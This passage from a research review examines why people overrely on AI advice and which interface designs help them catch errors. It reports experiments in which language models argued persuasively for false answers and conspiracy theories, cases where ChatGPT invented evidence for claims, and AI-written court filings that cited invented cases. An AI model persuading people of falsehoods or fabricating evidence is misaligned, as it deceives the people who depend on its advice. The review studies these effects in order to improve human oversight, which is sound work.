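How well people spotted false arguments depended on how confident they were beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have given the answer away. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. The researchers' statistical model put this gap at about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of the gap came from people who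 were confident and right, and so had some knowledge to test the argument against. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people held with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which language models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whom the models had encouraged to believe the theory rated them as more informative than those argued out of it did. A later correction reversed the increase in belief.

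The difference between conversations and hints shows what written reasons add. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback who disagreed with the adviser in the first four rounds switched to its answer at these rates:

| Advice | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.9 |
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −0.2 |

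People who received only hints could not tell right advice from wrong, while those who could question the adviser and read its reasons could do so moderately well. Yet the hint group rejected 68% of the wrong answers, and the conversation group rejected only 52%. Reasons made people better at judging the advice, but also so much more willing to agree with it that they caught fewer errors.

Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the advantage for true claims may not come entirely from their being true. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned answer mid-conversation, almost always when that answer was false. Without those few conversations, the pooled advantage falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers also point out that a model may argue better for whichever answer it would have given anyway, which on these questions was usually the true one.

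The model had been told to defend nearly every wrong answer in these conversations, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. A model might argue less convincingly, or more convincingly, for a mistake it was not told to defend. Si and colleagues and Palod and colleagues used real model mistakes, but with only 16 and 25 people per group, respectively.

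## Why can an explanation raise agreement without improving error detection?

People who read a language model's reasons often became more likely to agree with it without catching more mistakes, much like people who saw a vehicle planner's graphs or a classifier's highlighted words. Researchers have proposed several causes. More than one could be at work, but they would call for different remedies.

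| Account | Why wrong advice gets through | What should reduce overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | The explanation gives reasons only for the system's answer | Reasons for the other answers too |
| Surface features | Readers judge an explanation by its quotations, fluency or familiar words | Explanations whose visible features go with correct answers |
| Cost of checking | Checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth | Easier checks, or more to gain from being right |
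| Verifiability | The explanation doesn't show whether the answer is right | Explanations that let the reader confirm or refute the answer |
| Overload | Extra information uses up attention | Less information |

### Reasons for only one side

If the reasons in an explanation sway people, they should agree with the system's answer more often whether it is right or wrong, and more persuasive explanations should increase agreement more.

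*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

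People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw no explanation, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This fits the idea that one-sided reasons raise agreement whether or not the prediction is right. But more persuasive explanations did not raise agreement further, and people who read the extremely persuasive ones relied on the predictions less than people who read the neutral ones. The exaggerated and manipulative language in the extremely persuasive explanations may have put readers off.

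Si and colleagues tested whether arguments for both answers would help more than a one-sided explanation. In their fact-checking experiment, they showed one group ChatGPT's case for a claim beside its case against it, without a verdict. When ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation would have been wrong, people who saw both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only that explanation. When it would have been right, seeing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%.

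In signal detection terms, adding the second argument left d′ at about 0.75 and moved c from about −0.8 to −0.2. People became less inclined to side with ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was wrong, although 16 people per group is too few to rule out a modest improvement. The arguments were hard to choose between because ChatGPT could invent evidence for either. For example, one argument supported the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager by stating that he did, while the opposing argument correctly put him fifth.

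Explanations that compare two answers don't always reduce overreliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, participants who read why the AI preferred its answer to an alternative overrelied about as often as those who read an ordinary explanation. The alternative was not a better choice than the AI's wrong answer, and the text still argued for the AI, so an explanation that mentions two answers can be as one-sided as an ordinary one.

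### Judging by appearance

Readers may also use the wrong clues to judge whether an explanation is sound. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in quizbowl, an academic trivia competition, with 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave its final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

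Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have (overreliance), and did not adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where their own was wrong (underreliance). These rates are far lower than in most of the experiments with online workers, but the overreliance rate misses many cases where teams could accept wrong advice. In about half of the decisions, the team had no answer or was unsure of it. Teams then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. The overreliance rate mostly leaves these cases out, because a team without an answer has no correct answer to give up.

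Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer included understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and coherent reasoning (72%). The best predictors of the team's choice included quotations (70%) and word overlap (63%). Only one feature ranked among the top six for both: whether the explanation tied its reasoning to evidence such as specific clues in the question.

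This is some of the most direct evidence that people trust features that don't show whether an answer is right. It is only a correlation, though, since an AI may quote more when a question is easier. A language model scored the explanations for understanding and coherence, and a player with a few seconds to decide may not be able to judge either. The explanations also seem to have mattered less than the answers. When a researcher coded the teams' reasons for revising their answers, 54.8% of decisions rested on agreement with an AI, 35.0% on the players' own knowledge and only 4.4% on an explanation.

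AI agreement also misled teams. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10%.

### The cost of checking

An operator can do a task herself, check the system's answer, or accept it unchecked. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose among these strategies by weighing benefits such as accuracy and pay against drawbacks such as effort and time. They see overreliance as at least partly a choice that depends on circumstances, rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

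*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) states the central idea as a comparison, in which a rational person skips the check when it costs more than the risk of accepting a wrong answer. A simple formula for when checking is worthwhile is:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, r is the chance that a check finds the error and leads to the right answer, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and C is the effort the check takes. An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by lowering C or raising r. If it does neither, there is no reason to expect people to miss fewer errors. An explanation should also make little difference on easy tasks, which people can check without help.

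Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model in five experiments with 731 people, some of whose results counted in more than one experiment. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate. Its explanation was the route to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

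| What the researchers varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance on large mazes (50 × 50) but not on small (10 × 10) or medium ones (25 × 25) |
| Highlighted route or a written list of turns | 340 | More overreliance with the written list on medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the explanation made the error | 286 | Less overreliance when the error was more obvious |
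| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They valued routes more on medium mazes than on small ones, and more when highlighted than when written |

On large mazes, the highlighted route also made people more accurate overall, so it did more than make them more suspicious of the AI. The written list contained the same route but helped no more than giving no explanation, because people had to match each "left" or "up" to the maze.

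The bonus experiment varied the benefit in the formula. If the advice is wrong one time in five, a check that always finds and corrects the error is worth an average of a fifth of a cent on a maze that pays 1 cent, and 10 cents on a maze that pays 50. People overrelied less when more money was at stake, which suggests that overreliance is not a fixed habit.

Other results are less convincing. The model predicted that highlighting would help on medium mazes, but it did not. People still gave up more pay for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, which suggests they valued the effort it saved even where it did not help them catch errors. In the experiment on obvious errors, overreliance fell to 0% when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw that version. It is also unrealistic, because a system that could detect exactly where its route had failed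 would not need to recommend that route.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that their model also explains the disappointing results of Bansal and colleagues, because the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the arguments about logic questions were too hard to check. This is plausible, but without a measure of effort for each task, almost any failure could be blamed on an explanation that took too much effort to use. The model also doesn't easily explain why agreement rises. If an explanation makes checking no easier, people should overrely as much as they would without one, as they did with the written list of turns, but in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues they overrelied more.

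### Can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, focus on what an explanation would have to contain to be useful. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person tell whether this particular answer is right.
2. Most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer, for example by showing which features counted most.
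3. That is weak evidence, because a system can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one.
4. In many tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can confirm the answer at the time, however good the explanation.
5. Explanations will therefore rarely make a person and an AI together more accurate than the better of the two alone. The exceptions are tasks where the explanation makes the answer quick to check.

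The large maze fits the argument well. Finding the exit takes a long search, but tracing a highlighted route is quick. If the route is valid, the answer is right, and if it crosses a wall, the person knows not to rely on it, although another route to the same exit might exist. By the same argument, explanations will fail when they don't let people check the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and someone who reads only the highlights cannot spot the mistake.

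Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests of explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tests where it did, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not do better, and in the remaining three, they did better even without explanations. This pattern is unusually clear for a literature with such mixed results, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published.

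The vehicle task from the Australian experiments fits Fok and Weld's argument less well. Participants could check the Recommender's scores against the map, but only one figure at a time, and greater transparency did not lead them to reject more wrong advice. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much effort an explanation saves. This makes their argument more accurate but harder to distinguish from the cost-benefit model.

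Evidence from fact-checking supports a modest version of the argument. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they supported the AI's verdict or its degree of certainty. People who read these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who had no explanation. This is better than the usual result, although the paper warns that a system could mislead people by choosing evidence selectively.

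When people in Si and colleagues' experiment correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim, deliberately worded oddly, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City. A reader could catch this error without knowing anything about Hughes, because the facts in the explanation supported the claim.

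### Too much information

A longer explanation takes up attention that the operator could have spent on the task. Raees and Papangelis note that harder tasks add to this load and that studies of reliance often ignore task difficulty. Overload should make people slower, and less accurate whether the advice is right or wrong.

The evidence for overload is thin. Adding a time stamp to RoboLeader's reasons undid most of their benefit, but the workload ratings gave little support for overload as the cause. Si and colleagues gave one group both Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation, and another group only the passages. The group with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, against 2.5 for the other group. They were right less often when ChatGPT was wrong (43% against 54%), but more often when it was right (87% against 79%). Overload should have lowered both figures, so the pattern looks more like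 greater agreement with ChatGPT, although the groups were small.

### Which accounts do the experiments separate?

The maze experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They also show that a system can give its reasoning without making people more willing to agree, since the written list of turns did not increase overreliance. But a list of turns isn't much of an argument, so this result doesn't show that reasons written in prose are harmless.

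The results for two-sided explanations suggest that one-sidedness mainly affects how readily people agree. Verifiability affects whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation could be both one-sided and hard to verify, which would explain why removing the bias towards agreement doesn't necessarily raise d′.

One-sidedness is harder to separate from surface features because few experiments change one without the other. A fluent paragraph that quotes its sources and argues for a wrong answer has both problems. The extremely persuasive explanations did not separate the two effects either, because their style changed along with the strength of their arguments.

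The effort of checking and verifiability overlap even more, because an explanation that lets people verify an answer usually also makes checking easier. An experiment could separate their effects by raising the reward on two tasks, one with a checkable explanation and one without. If effort is the only obstacle, a higher reward should help people catch more errors on both tasks. If Fok and Weld are right, it should help much less on the task without a checkable explanation. Effort is probably not the only obstacle, since readers in the flawed-reasoning study missed about six in ten omissions even when researchers asked them to look for errors.

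### When is it sensible to check less?

Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld object to treating every accepted error as a lapse. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she should accept the AI's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. They therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what she could know at the time.

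The time that checking takes strengthens this defence. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 decisions, the advice is right in 95% of them, and a two-minute check catches half of the errors. Checking everything takes about 33 hours and catches 25 errors, or 80 minutes of work per error caught. If a mistake takes 20 minutes to correct later, she should accept the advice and spend the time on other work. The participants in the decision-risk study who verified less and were just as accurate may have made a similar calculation.

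An AI's record does not justify deferring to it if the operator's job is to check it independently. As Fok and Weld point out, an operator who always defers cannot do better than the AI, so her employer should not count her as a safeguard.

Skipping checks can also be a mistake when an operator judges every case by the system's average reliability. Photographers often trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it makes mistakes. An operator who knows where her system is weak can likewise check only those cases and the decisions where a mistake would be especially harmful. The harm may also fall on someone else. A clinician who skips a check saves her own time, but the patient suffers most from a wrong diagnosis, so a choice that is sensible for her may be worse overall.

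An operator also has to know how accurate the system is compared with herself, which is difficult even for people who see its mistakes. In another part of the quizbowl games, AI teammates could answer questions on their own, and teams could silence a teammate they distrusted. Eight of the nine teams scored more by doing this than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. But 73% of the decisions to silence a teammate came later than the best moment, when it might already have lost the team points. This is a harsh standard because the best moment is clear only in hindsight, but the players were experienced and had an incentive to act promptly.

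A convincing explanation can make someone believe that she has checked the answer when she has only read the explanation. She has then spent time on it without being any better protected against a wrong answer, as happened to many readers of ChatGPT's wrong explanations.

One person's reasonable shortcut may also spread to others. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated people who learned from their peers, and verification collapsed when they could see others using AI answers without checking them. The simulation used no data from real workplaces and held the AI's quality constant. In a real workplace, the AI could get worse after people had stopped checking it, leaving them to rely on an outdated record of its accuracy.

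## Which designs have helped people catch errors?

Designs meant to help operators catch errors can change when the automated advice appears, what comes with it, or how easily people can check it. A design helps if people reject more wrong advice, but it may also slow them down or lead them to reject more correct advice. The best-documented improvement comes from having people think before they see the advice, though later tests have had mixed results.

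### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs", or must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They analysed the decisions of 199 online workers, who had to choose the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in each photographed meal and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved. It was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the richest ingredient and suggested replacing the next richest. Its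 explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation right away, sometimes with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

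| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different wrong choice | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing increased the rate at which people rejected wrong advice by 16 percentage points, one of the larger gains in this literature. But in about half of those rejections, people chose another wrong ingredient. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice, so people with no AI still did far better on the same meals.

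Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The published averages imply that they chose correctly on about 72% of those meals when the advice appeared at once and 67% with forcing. In 100 meals, forcing would therefore add about five correct choices where the AI was wrong and remove about four where it was right. A rough calculation from these rates gives a d′ of 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, and a c of −0.5 without forcing and −0.2 with it. People became less inclined to agree with the AI and probably somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

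The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and only one required an answer before the advice appeared, so the experiment does not show that deciding first caused the improvement. A 30-second delay or a button may work as well. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

### Have later tests repeated the gain?

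The later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. If forcing works mainly on people who would have thought hard anyway, it gives the least protection to the operators who need it most. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts.

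*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a better result for a related design, in which the AI asked users questions. People used AI support first without the questions and then with them, and with the questions they followed more right suggestions and fewer wrong ones. Practice could explain some of this improvement but probably not all of it, because reliance stayed about the same across the two phases when people received detailed reasoning instead.

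Deciding first also gives a person an opinion to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 decisions by 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point of confidence would lower that chance to 37%. The analysis controlled for whether the AI and the person were right, so confident people resisted good advice as well as bad. Confidence protects people from bad advice only if it is justified, and in the experiments with deliberately wrong advisers it often was not.

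Effort also matters after the advice appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many interfaces let people accept advice with one click but make them do the task themselves if they reject it. Designers could probably help people catch some errors by making corrections easier, without slowing anybody down.

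de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions. Buçinca and colleagues' study took 15 minutes on average. A dispatcher who must type her own answer before every recommendation might think carefully on the first day and type whatever is quickest by the end of the month.

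### Information without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision. A participant who chose to replace the potatoes learns why the AI would replace the carrots, but nothing about her own choice. He argues for decision support that starts from the hypotheses a person is considering. A simpler alternative is to show the information without a recommendation, so that people can't just agree with the machine.

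Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with the vehicle task. They expected people without a recommendation to study the extra information more closely and gain more from it. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw graphs of the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third saw those graphs and how the system had calculated the scores. The system recommended the wrong vehicle in 17.5% of missions, and in some others it made a harmless mistake in its calculations. After each mission, the two groups with extra information said whether that information had been accurate.

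| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle, all participants | 85% | 89% |
| Chose the right vehicle, with extra information | 86% | 91% |
| Judged correctly whether the information was accurate | 94% | 93% |
| Time for a correct decision | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |

People did seem to study the information more closely without a recommendation. They were better at judging its accuracy, and they found the work more demanding than people who were given no information. The gain in judging accuracy was statistically significant but only one percentage point, which is less than one extra correct judgement in 60 missions. Having a recommendation added more than two correct vehicle choices over the same number of missions.

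When people had a recommendation, those who also had the extra information chose the right vehicle more often than those who did not, by about half a standard deviation. Without a recommendation, the information made no significant difference. This pattern was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. It comes from separate planned comparisons, and a significant gain in one condition and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the two gains differ. The direct test of whether the effect of information depended on the recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28). The experiment does not support the idea that removing the recommendation makes information more useful, but it is only weak evidence that removing it makes information less useful.

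People who had the information also took longer to make a correct decision than those who did not (17.8 seconds against 14.2). The more detailed display was quicker to use than the less detailed one (15.7 seconds against 19.9), probably because its symbols showed at a glance which conditions the system had counted. When a recommendation was present, information raised d′ and also made people more inclined to agree, as in the group's earlier experiments.

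Participants were very good at spotting faulty information. The information was accurate in roughly two-thirds of missions, so always answering "accurate" would have scored far below participants' 93%. Having to answer the question may have helped, since people who know they will have to judge the information have a reason to check it. Every group with extra information had to answer the question, so the experiment can't show how much difference this made. Gegoff and colleagues also told participants after each mission whether they had been right, which employers can seldom do.

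### Confidence instead of reasons

In the vehicle experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, neither reasons for the advice nor a confidence label led people to reject more wrong advice overall.

The label did change behaviour from one mission to the next:

| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 90% | 60% |
| Right advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
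| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Time for a correct decision | 10.3 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

People who saw no labels rejected 73% of wrong advice. The researchers assigned the labels to missions at random within the proportions in the table, so the missions under each label should have been about equally hard. The warning label therefore seems to have done almost nothing to help people catch errors, while the reassuring label lowered the rejection rate by about nine percentage points. Only a fifth of the errors carried the reassuring label, so this drop barely changes the average.

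The labels also could not have helped much. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an operator with a d′ of 1.85, about what these participants had, would make about 88 correct decisions in 100 by using the labels perfectly, compared with 86 without them. A label that separates advice that is 90% reliable from advice that is 60% reliable adds little to what she can work out by looking at the mission.

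Pilots gained more from McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) icing display, which graphed how the system's confidence changed from case to case. Pilots who had it were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many pilots with the display rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

Other attempts to repeat the benefit have mostly failed. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images of dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, and gave them an aid that stated its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit in their ship experiment, and in the meal experiment a confidence figure did no better than an explanation alone. In *Engaging with AI*, however, people who saw the AI's confidence followed its advice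 more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The results may differ because confidence separated right advice from wrong better in some tasks than in others, but few of these experiments deliberately varied how well it did so.

### Telling people where the system fails

A description of a system's weak spots can be more informative than a confidence figure, because it tells the operator which cases to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people short descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI tended to fail. The descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three tasks. This result and a similar one from Spitzer and colleagues are promising, but they come from only a few experiments.

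General warnings do much less. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no notice. Charts of the AI's past performance may even do harm, since in *Engaging with AI* they appeared to make people rely on it more, including when it was wrong.

The drawbacks of a failure description depend on how people use it. Suppose the planning software at the military base makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Twenty-five involve wet roads, including 12 of the wrong ones. An operator who knows the software is weak on wet roads and rejects all 25 catches 12 errors but also throws away 13 good recommendations. If she checks the 25 instead, she may catch the same 12 errors with a quarter of the effort of checking everything, and keep the good recommendations.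 The other 8 errors are spread over the remaining 75 recommendations, which she may now examine less closely. The "highly confident" label seems to have had that effect in the vehicle task.

Testers can also find and describe a weakness that has produced errors before, but no description will cover a fault that appears for the first time. Blanchard and colleagues add that the studies they reviewed kept the subject matter fixed, for example by asking only medical questions, so it is still unknown whether people check more carefully when they move from a safe subject to a risky one.

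### Sources and contradictions

People in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model cited sources or contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it seem complete. Consistent with this, people who received explanations rated the responses more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions.

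In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who read Wikipedia passages did better than people who read ChatGPT's explanations when ChatGPT was wrong, but they took longer and did somewhat worse when it was right. The Wikipedia readers saw no answer from ChatGPT, so the experiment didn't test whether adding sources to its explanations would help.

Citations help people catch errors only if someone checks them. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for submitting AI-written filings that cited invented cases, which the lawyers could have discovered by looking the cases up. Drawing attention to sources may not be enough either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which doing so made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

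Contradictions are good clues to errors, but they are harder to use as a design. Two conflicting statements can't both be true, and readers caught most of the contradictions that Park and colleagues planted. But a designer cannot make a model contradict itself whenever it is wrong. She could ask the model the same question several times and show any disagreement. This could mislead people when the answers agree, since buyers in the used-car experiment treated two matching verdicts from one model as confirmation. Another option is to highlight the words the model was least confident about. Blanchard and colleagues say such highlighting has changed people's behaviour, but they doubt that organisations would choose to show it to customers.

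### Warnings that automation is near its limits

All of these designs concern the advice that automation gives. Woods and Sarter most wanted a display of the automation's behaviour, one that would warn a crew in stages as an autopilot ran out of authority. They proposed prototypes that would vary in how strongly the signal drew attention, when it came and how much detail it gave.

Three lines of research come close to testing displays that show operators how near the automation is to its limit. Graded alarms add an intermediate stage, "potentially too high", between "ok" and "too high", and studies by Wiczorek and colleagues found that they had advantages over two-stage alarms. This supports warning in stages, but the stages show how likely a dangerous event is, not how near the automation is to its limit. McGuirl and Sarter's icing display showed when the system was unsure of its advice,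 which is a different kind of limit. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports nuclear simulator experiments in which displays of what the automation was doing had mixed effects on how well operators detected deviations in the plant.

None of these studies measures how soon a crew notices that an autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can correct. A direct test could recreate Norman's fuel leak in a simulator, with the autopilot compensating for a slowly growing imbalance, and record how long before that limit each crew noticed. Researchers would also need to count how often crews needlessly disconnected an autopilot that was coping well with turbulence, because otherwise a display that simply made pilots nervous would look like a success.

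### Evidence from outside the system's argument

To catch an error in a system's model of its surroundings, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on that model. The designs differ in whether they provide such evidence.

| Design | Where the evidence comes from | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The operator's own judgement of the case | She has to know something about the case |
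| Extra information, with or without a recommendation | The system's own calculations | She has to compare them with the original data |
| Confidence | Usually the system itself | A system can be confident in a false record |
| Failure descriptions | Past results, checked against the truth | They cover known weaknesses, not the present case |
| Sources | Documents that other people wrote | The system chooses them, and she has to open them |
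| Contradictions | The answer itself | Many errors leave none |
| Limit displays | The automation's effort compared with its physical limits | A faulty sensor can mislead the display as well |

Of these designs, only sources and the operator's own judgement can supply independent evidence about a particular case. Failure descriptions are also independent of the system's argument, but they can only point the operator to the cases that need checking. A limit display might have warned the China Airlines crew, but on the 737 MAX, one that used the same faulty sensor as MCAS would have been wrong too.

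At the east gate, neither a confidence figure nor a clearer explanation of the software's reasoning would show the operator that vehicle 1 now has a night camera. If she had chosen a vehicle before seeing the advice, she might have picked vehicle 1, but only if she already knew about the camera. A note that the equipment records are often out of date would give her a reason to check, and a link to the technicians' log would let her find the camera in a few seconds.
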